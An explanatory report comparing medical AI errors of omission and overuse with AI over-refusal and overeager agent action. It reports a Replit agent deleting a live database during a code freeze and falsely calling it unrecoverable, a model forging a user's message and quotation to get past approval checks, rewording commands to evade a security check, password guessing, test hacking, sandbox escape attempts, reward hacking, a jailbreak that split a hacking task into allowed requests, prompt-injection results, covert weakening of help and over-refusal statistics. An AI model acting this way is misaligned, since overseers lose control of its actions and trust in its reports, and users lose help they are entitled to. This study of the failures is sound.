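*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed measurement of both errors. The researchers took 100 real requests for advice that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists in ten fields, such as cardiology and dermatology. They asked eight models for good and bad recommendations on each case. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 possible actions, about 42 per case, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic.

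Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action on a nine-point scale adapted from RAND's. They judged whether the action's expected benefit outweighed its expected harm, and how badly a patient could suffer if a doctor made the wrong choice. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed. Another model then compared each system's written answer with the list.

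The July 2026 version focuses on 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Wu and colleagues tested most of them in May and June. The table gives the share of cases in which following the advice could have caused severe harm. The names and the 8.9% come from *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026).

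| Source of advice | Cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|
| Best clinical tool | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.5, the best general model | 8.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, the worst | About 25% |
| Doing nothing | 37% |

Klaus and MacCarthy conclude that GPT-5.5 gives potentially dangerous answers to almost one health question in ten, but the questions they used were cases that had puzzled a doctor, and most people ask chatbots easier ones. The figures are also ratings of written advice, not counts of injured patients. Even the worst model did better than doing nothing, though only by about a third.

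Phull, Doximity's chief medical officer, reports in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (2026) that the company's clinical tool beat two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on the test, but gives no harm rates for any of them. The advantage of clinical tools may depend on the test, since Vishwanath and colleagues (2026) found that general models did better on other medical benchmarks.

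### Why most of the severe errors were omissions

Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Like the 95.7% in the study of American veterans, this is a share of errors, so it depends on how many chances the systems had to make each kind. For example, if a list contained 200 actions that would be dangerous to leave out and 50 that would be dangerous to recommend, a model that got 10% of each group wrong would make 20 omissions and 5 dangerous recommendations. Omissions would be 80% of its errors, even though its error rate was the same for both groups.

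How an error is classified also depends on the wording of the list. In one NOHARM case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted severely to an infusion, and her doctor asked whether she could have the next one. GPT-5.5's advice was to cancel it and refer her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's advice was to go ahead slowly, with extra drugs to prevent a reaction. Because Gemini's advice included a dangerous infusion and left out the instruction to cancel it, it could count as a harmful recommendation, an omission, or both.

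A dangerous suggestion that none of the eight original models made might be missing from the list, and would then go unscored. The raters also ignored costs and put many wasteful actions in an "uncertain" category, where they cannot count as severe errors. The study therefore provides little evidence about the grey zone where much overuse occurs.

Counting only the harmful advice a system gives can make errors of commission look more common than errors of omission. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that in a study of 16 Kenyan clinics, 7.8% of consultations included a harmful AI recommendation. Of these, 46% involved an unsuitable drug and 32% left out an important possible diagnosis. Clinicians followed the harmful advice at least partly in 59% of cases, although a later review found that no patient had suffered as a result.

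Nearly all the models in NOHARM scored lower on covering needed actions than on avoiding unsuitable ones. This is better evidence that omission is the main weakness than the 80% figure is, because both scores are percentages weighted by severity and so depend less on the length of the list.

### Emergencies and minor complaints in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within four days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested how well it judged urgency (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). It was then running on a small model, gpt-5-mini. The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with and without test results or other measurements, and varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. This gave 960 questions. The chatbot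 had to choose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

The AI recommended too low a level of care in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (52%), each time telling the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It recommended too high a level in 83 of 128 answers about minor complaints (65%), but never sent any of those patients to an emergency department.

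A general instruction to be more careful would not have solved this. If the chatbot had moved every answer up one level of urgency, it would have sent all 64 emergency patients to hospital, but also 123 patients who could safely have waited a day. It would also have sent the 45 people it had correctly told to stay at home to a doctor. The error was mostly in judging which patients needed more urgent care. Test results reduced this error for minor complaints, whose urgency the chatbot overestimated in 95% of cases without the results and 34% with them.

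But some of those overestimates were reasonable. When a man with a sore throat had not been tested for strep (a bacterial infection), the chatbot told him to see a doctor in 13 of 16 answers. It never did so when he reported a negative test. Ramaswamy and colleagues counted the 13 answers as errors, although a doctor might also have wanted the test.

The 52% figure is based on only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The chatbot made no such errors in a separate set of 128 answers about strokes, meningitis and other textbook emergencies. Including those answers would have reduced the rate to 17%, so the study does not show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies.

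The chatbot also did not reliably show a banner with a crisis line. For one man with suicidal thoughts, the banner always appeared when the question contained no test results but never when it included normal blood test results, which are no reason to withhold a crisis line.

### Replies and tests of newer models

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". In a fuller reply to Medical Economics, the company said people normally answer follow-up questions, which the test did not allow. Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued that the chatbot would be unlikely to do better with real patients, because they would give less complete information.

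In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the same 60 descriptions to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in Australia. The error rate on the four emergency descriptions depended heavily on how the models had to answer.

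| Form of question and answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|
| Original question, choice of four levels | 17% |
| Question in a patient's words, free answer | 50% |
| Question in a patient's words, choice of four levels | 21% |

In free-text answers, the models typically told the asthma patient to be seen within hours. They told a diabetic patient without test results to check his blood sugar and go to the emergency department if it was high or he could not check it. Two of the six models also graded all the free-text answers, and often put this advice in the "24 to 48 hours" category because the scale had no level for "today". A doctor who reviewed a sample judged 20 of 23 answers safe, and disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department.

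This is a strong objection to the 52% figure, but not to the whole study. ChatGPT Health underrated ketoacidosis in 5 of 32 answers, all of them to questions that included blood results confirming it. The six newer models advised hospital care for that patient every time, whatever the format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also acknowledge that the models generated a new answer for each format, so some of the difference may come from the advice itself rather than the grading.

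Later models differ considerably. A November 2026 study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, compared three models' answers to patients' questions about breathing and the lungs, using 150 answers from each model.

| Model | Urgency rated too low | Urgency rated too high | Too low in high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% | 8% |
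| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% | 22% |

ChatGPT-5.5 underrated urgency about a third as often as Grok 4.1 and overrated it no more often, so its ratings were more accurate, not just more cautious. It still underrated the urgency of 4 of the 50 high-risk cases.

### What doctors and patients did with the advice

Wu and colleagues randomly varied whether 101 American doctors could use AI on NOHARM cases, and scored their written plans for missing and unsuitable actions. Doctors with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than doctors limited to ordinary references, but still scored below the best models working alone. The doctors with AI often left out suitable recommendations from the model. If they had included them, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model's.

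Patients have more trouble. In a 2026 British trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues, about 1,300 members of the public worked through medical scenarios using a chatbot or whatever they would normally use. The models, which included GPT-4o, identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario directly. People using the same models did so in about a third of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than half, no better than people without a chatbot. This weakens OpenAI's argument that conversation would correct the errors, though newer models may ask better questions.

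The best evidence from real patients comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, where a GPT-4o tool checked clinicians' notes during visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool missed fewer important tests and prescribed fewer inappropriate drugs. The tool therefore reduced both underuse and overuse, as better targeting should. Treatment errors fell by 13% and diagnostic errors by 16%, according to *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025).

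A randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients recovered better when their clinicians had the tool. It covered 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians between April and July 2025. ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Antibiotic-related spending was lower with the tool.

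The trial recorded only about 200 treatment failures, so it could have missed a modest benefit or harm. Two weeks of follow-up is also too short to show the effects of some of the care that matters most. A Penda clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would normally have missed. Even without a referral, the child might well have seemed fine at 14 days.

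### Fewer recommendations and safer ones

The first version of NOHARM, from December 2025, also scored models on restraint, the share of their recommendations that were clearly appropriate rather than of uncertain value. Across 177 models and combinations of models, safety was highest at a moderate level of restraint. Models that recommended very little left out important care, and those that recommended very freely included harmful care.

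Wu and colleagues then changed the instructions. One prompt instructed models to avoid harm at all costs and give no more than five recommendations unless more were necessary, and another instructed them to maximise benefit and minimise harm. GPT-5 was initially restrained and became safer when the instructions made it less restrained. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended more freely, became less safe. In the newer version, asking for complete answers improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse.

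The safety score probably favoured long lists of recommendations too much, because it did not penalise actions of uncertain value. A patient who follows such a list may have several tests of doubtful value, each of which can cause a false alarm or lead to overdiagnosis. Having a second model review the first one's answer avoids some of the trade-off between missing and unsuitable actions, as the final advice usually scored better on the two combined.

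A chatbot that refused every NOHARM question would never recommend anything dangerous, but unless its users got advice elsewhere, they would be no better off than in the "do nothing" comparison. The Stanford doctors could ask a specialist, but for someone who cannot reach a doctor, a refusal may mean going without care.

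## AI assistants that refuse too much or do too much

Over-refusal is when an AI system declines a legitimate request or waters down its help. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by running commands or operating a computer, and its action is overeager when it does more than its user asked for or authorised. Over-refusal resembles underuse in medicine, and overeager action resembles overuse.

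### An example of each error

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, refused many harmless biology requests. Classifiers, which are separate programs, checked each exchange for signs of danger and could hand a request to a weaker model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, which were meant to test how well the model did useful work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. The company continued to block virology and toxicology, where knowledge that helps someone treat a disease can also help someone cause it.

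The best-known case of an AI agent doing too much happened in July 2025, when an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database. Jason Lemkin, an investor, was using the agent to build an app, and the database held records on about 1,200 executives and about as many companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so the agent was supposed to change nothing without his permission. The agent also wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it with Replit's ordinary rollback feature. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would keep test databases separate from live ones.

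AI assistants can refuse too much and do too much in the same task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an employee who told the model to post a review of some code. The model passed the job to a second agent, which refused because the order had not come directly from a person. Fable 5.1 then started another agent with a message in the employee's name. The message falsely claimed that the employee had written the review, and it told the agent not to ask for confirmation. A separate safety check blocked the command. The employee had wanted the review posted, so the refusal was arguably too cautious, but Fable 5.1's response to it was much worse.

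### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers usually measure over-refusal with harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, contains 250 of them, such as how to "kill" (stop) a running Python program. It also contains 200 requests that a model should refuse, so that a model can't get a perfect score by answering everything. Llama 2, then Meta's main model, refused 38% of the harmless questions outright.

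Justin Cui and colleagues followed in 2024 with OR-Bench, a set of 80,000 such requests written by language models. The models that rejected the most harmful requests also tended to reject the most harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models therefore differed mainly in how readily they refused, and much less in how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones.

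Rates are now far lower. Anthropic tested its 2026 models on harmful and harmless requests in 16 sensitive areas and seven languages. It tested them without standing instructions on the API, the service that programmers use. On claude.ai, its consumer chatbot, it tested them with its usual instructions, including some about safety.

| Model | Harmful answers to harmful requests, API | Harmful answers to harmful requests, claude.ai | Refusals of harmless requests, API | Refusals of harmless requests, claude.ai |
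|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused fewer legitimate requests and gave fewer harmful answers than Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Changing the threshold for refusal would normally reduce one of these errors only by increasing the other. On the API, Fable 5.1 refused least often but gave harmful answers most often. Sonnet 5 shows a similar trade-off in coding. Anthropic reports that it refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

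Anthropic produced these figures with its classifiers switched off, which is why Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless requests in that test but nearly all of the biology questions in Vals AI's. Users are affected by how often the whole product turns them away. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that the classifiers handed about 8% of a broad set of work tasks to a weaker model, and most of those tasks were science questions. Anthropic said that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers would raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch but would still block some harmless work.

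Handing requests to a weaker model can make an agent easier to hack. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a file or web page for an agent to read. In the harder of two coding tests, the classifiers passed about 64% of requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded only on requests that Opus 4.8 handled, not on any of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 handled itself. The requests that triggered the classifiers may have been more dangerous to begin with, so Fable 5.1 might not have resisted all of those either. Still, the classifiers were meant to guard against hackers, and they probably made the agent more vulnerable to them. An extra check on incoming text reduced the attackers' success rate from 57% to 13%.

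Diluted help is harder to detect than a refusal. According to Breunig's *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (2026), Anthropic at first planned to weaken Fable 5's help with AI research invisibly. The company disclosed this policy in the model's system card, but users could not tell when it applied to them. Anthropic eventually backed down after researchers objected. For Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026, it instead limited some of the model's AI-research skills during training and announced this at launch. Some users still accuse Claude of secretly sabotaging their projects. Breunig suggests that a proactive model can also give that impression, so a user with a damaged project may not know whether the model did too little or too much.

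### Measuring overeager action

Testers measure overeager action by giving an agent a task, limits and an opportunity to break them. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an earlier Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time in a simulated live computer system, compared with 25% for the older Opus 4.5. The testers also ran a harder test based on coding sessions, in which they supplied the start of the model's response. Mythos Preview still acted destructively 18–25% of the time in that test, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6.

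OpenAI reports a similar improvement in GPT-6 Astra. In realistic browsing and office tasks, it was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or take other potentially destructive actions.

Anthropic also runs a broader audit, in which one model tests another in about 2,100 scenarios and a third model scores the results. One score covers "reckless tool-use", meaning consequential actions that go beyond the request and could be hard to reverse. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because the scenarios are deliberately unusual. Mythos 5.1 (Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards) was slightly more likely than Opus 5 to bypass a required human approval, but less likely to explore the limits of its permissions for no reason. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model was too eager to finish tasks and was not seeking control for its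 own sake.

The rates vary greatly with the choice of denominator, as they did in RAND's study of missed care. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs showed it working around a safety classifier. But when the company gave its models computer tasks that began at a login screen, with no password supplied, every model tried to guess one in every run. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 also hacked the test system in more serious ways. The results are compatible because most ordinary outputs give an agent no reason to break a rule. The login test is a better guide than the monitoring to what will happen when an agent gets stuck, but a worse guide to how often trouble occurs now.

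Anthropic traced the guessing to its own training. Some practice tasks started at a login screen without supplying the password, and a model could earn a reward by guessing it. The company found that about half of its computer-use training environments rewarded some kind of cheating or left room for it, and removed those environments from later training until it could improve them. Paying doctors for each procedure can encourage overuse in a similar way.

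### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft want their models to do

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, says that unhelpfulness has real downsides and is not automatically safe. It asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the best response to the whole group. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to cause a catastrophe. It should grant others even if most senders mean harm, because the answer could do little damage. The constitution recommends more caution when Claude works as an agent, and says that the moment before a destructive action is usually the best time to stop and ask a person.

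In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a training method called safe-completions with its model GPT-5. Earlier models had mostly learned to sort requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse. This works badly for a question such as how much current it takes to light a firework, which could come from a display technician or a bomb maker. The newer method scores the model's answer rather than relying on a guess about the user's intentions. A model loses points for unsafe content, with larger penalties for more dangerous content, and gains points for being as helpful as it can within those limits. Asked about the firework, it might explain the general principles and refer the user to the manufacturer's instructions. OpenAI found that GPT-5 answered such dual-use questions more safely than its predecessor, o3, and was also more helpful.

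Partial help is hard to grade, however. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to tell a drug user what dose to inject but explained how to inject more safely. The graders were strict by design and flagged answers like this for their practical detail. A doctor at a needle exchange might give the same advice, because it can prevent infections in someone who is going to inject anyway.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which the education technology magazine THE Journal reported in September 2026, mainly addresses overeager action. It ranks human control above finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there are no results to judge it by. But it addresses a real weakness, since Anthropic found that its models sometimes tried to break out of a sandbox (a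 sealed test environment) when a task was impossible inside it.

Microsoft's rule would sometimes waste a user's time. In one case Anthropic recorded, a faulty security check blocked every version-control command that Fable 5.1 needed, and the model reworded a command so that the check would not recognise it. Under Microsoft's rule, the model would have stopped, and the user would have lost some time but learned that the check was broken. In its constitution, Anthropic similarly prefers a model that reports failure to one that subverts a safeguard. A company can therefore consistently want its models to refuse fewer questions and to show more restraint when they act as agents.

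### Why chatbots may favour inaction

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (*PNAS*, 2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave moral dilemmas to several language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and to a representative sample of Americans. In some dilemmas, acting would do some harm but prevent more. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did, a tendency psychologists call omission bias.

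Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no". A model could advise against an action when asked whether to take it, then recommend it when the researchers reworded the question so that "no" meant acting. People did not show this bias. The researchers compared versions of a model with and without the training that turns it into a chatbot, and concluded that this training probably caused both biases.

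The study does not show that current chatbots refuse too much. It tested models from 2024 or earlier, and a preference in a hypothetical dilemma is not a refusal to help. It also provides little evidence about agents, which often do too much. The login tests suggest one reason, which is that companies train agents to finish tasks but train chatbots partly to avoid harmful answers.

In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found that many people would not vaccinate a child if the vaccine itself could kill, even when the disease would kill more children. If developers or the people who rate chatbots' answers share this omission bias, they may reward refusals that do more harm than good.

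### How many refusals is one prevented harm worth?

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones. It blocks 90 harmful requests and wrongly refuses 495 harmless ones. The filter does more good than harm only if blocking one harmful request prevents more harm than 5.5 wrongful refusals (495 ÷ 90) cause.

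| Filter | Harms blocked | People wrongly refused | Refusals per harm blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: stops 90% of harmful and 5% of harmless requests | 90 | 495 | 5.5 |
| Stricter: stops 99% and 20% | 99 | 1,980 | 20 |
| Better targeted: stops 90% and 1% | 90 | 99 | 1.1 |

Compared with the original filter, the stricter filter blocks 9 more harms and refuses 1,485 more people, or 165 for each extra harm prevented. Its overall average of 20 refusals per harm prevented looks tolerable but obscures this difference. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found the same problem with averages in heart testing.

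The result also depends on how rare harmful requests are. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, the original filter would refuse about 55 innocent people for each harm it blocked. That could be justified if the harm were a biological weapon, but not if it were a rude joke. Even when 1% of requests are harmful, 85% of the people the original filter stops have done nothing wrong, so a company cannot judge a filter by how many requests it blocks.

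In Anthropic's tests, the standing instructions on claude.ai reduced Fable 5.1's harmful answers by 4.86 percentage points and increased its refusals of harmless requests by 0.34 points. As a rough estimate, if 1% of 10,000 requests were harmful, the instructions would prevent about 5 harmful answers and cause about 34 needless refusals, or roughly 7 for each harmful answer prevented. The true ratio is probably much lower, because Anthropic tested harmless requests on sensitive subjects, which a model is more likely to refuse than an ordinary request, such as one for a recipe. However, many of the answers counted as harmful were mild.

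A block also matters less if the person can get the answer elsewhere, so dangerous information that is already widely available in libraries is a poor target for a filter. If half of the 90 harmful requesters found what they wanted on another website, the original filter would prevent only 45 harms, and the number of people wrongly refused for each harm prevented would double to 11. If half of the people wrongly refused could also easily get help elsewhere, the number left without help for each harm prevented would be about 5.5.

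### Where the comparison with medicine holds

Neither the three companies nor Cheung and colleagues base their positions on underuse and overuse in medicine. The comparison is an analogy, and its strength depends on how closely refusing too much resembles underuse and doing too much resembles overuse.

The distinction between threshold and targeting errors also applies well to AI assistants. A chatbot that refuses every question about viruses resembles an insurer that limits every patient's opioid dose, because both ignore differences between the people affected. Better information about the person helps here too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes programmes in which organisations doing useful biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for the version with looser safeguards. This should help vetted laboratories without giving everyone the same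 access. A student or independent researcher with no institution to vouch for them may still be unable to get it.

The harm from a refusal, like the harm from missed care, is hard to see, because someone turned away by a chatbot may just close the window. Overeager actions are easier to notice. Lemkin saw that his database was gone and said so publicly, but few people would report a chatbot that declined to explain a blood test. A company that relies on complaints will therefore probably undercount refusals and correct them too slowly.

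An agent can ask the user before it deletes anything, rather than refusing or going ahead without asking. Doctors do much the same when they share a decision with a patient. But people soon stop reading confirmation boxes if they see one every minute. The agent must also be unable to give the approval itself. In another case from Anthropic's monitoring, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 passed it with a quotation the user had never written.

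### Where the comparison weakens

Medicine has far better evidence about consequences than AI research does. The trial in Chinese villages counted how many people died with and without better treatment for high blood pressure. Nobody has run a trial that counts deaths caused by chatbots' refusals. Researchers know how often a model refuses harmless requests, but not what happens to the people it refuses. A company could randomly give some users a less cautious model and later ask both groups whether they had solved their problem. But deaths would be so rare and have so many causes that even a very large trial might not detect a difference in deaths between the groups.

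AI assistants also face some hostile users who disguise what they want. Most doctors do not have this problem, although those who prescribe opioids see some patients who invent pain to get drugs. Trajectory Labs, a company, spent about 74 hours trying to get hacking tools out of Fable 5.1. In the ten sessions that came closest, its testers split the job into requests that Anthropic's rules allowed, such as explanations and small programs. In four of those sessions they ended up with a working attack, though only with the help of a weaker model. A filter that judges each request separately cannot stop this without refusing many ordinary programmers. Asking people about their intentions does not help much either, because an attacker can lie, and Mythos 5.1 was more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authority that it could not check.

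An AI model can repeat one mistake across millions of conversations. If ChatGPT needlessly refused one in 1,000 of the 40 million people who ask it about their health each day, 40,000 people a day would go without an answer. Patients can get a second opinion because individual doctors make different mistakes, but asking the same chatbot again may well produce the same refusal. The closest medical equivalent is a bad guideline that thousands of doctors follow. But a company can correct a model quickly. Anthropic removed most of Fable 5's biology blocks with one change, while the CDC took six years to revise its opioid guideline.

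Finally, some mistakes are easier to undo than others. An untreated stroke can leave permanent damage, which is one reason critics of the "too much medicine" movement worry about missed care. Someone whom a chatbot refuses can usually rephrase the question, try another model or ask a person. An agent's actions often can't be undone, and Lemkin would have lost his data for good if the rollback had failed. The critics' argument therefore applies best when a chatbot refuses someone in an emergency who has nobody else to ask, but it is a poor reason to let an agent delete files without permission.
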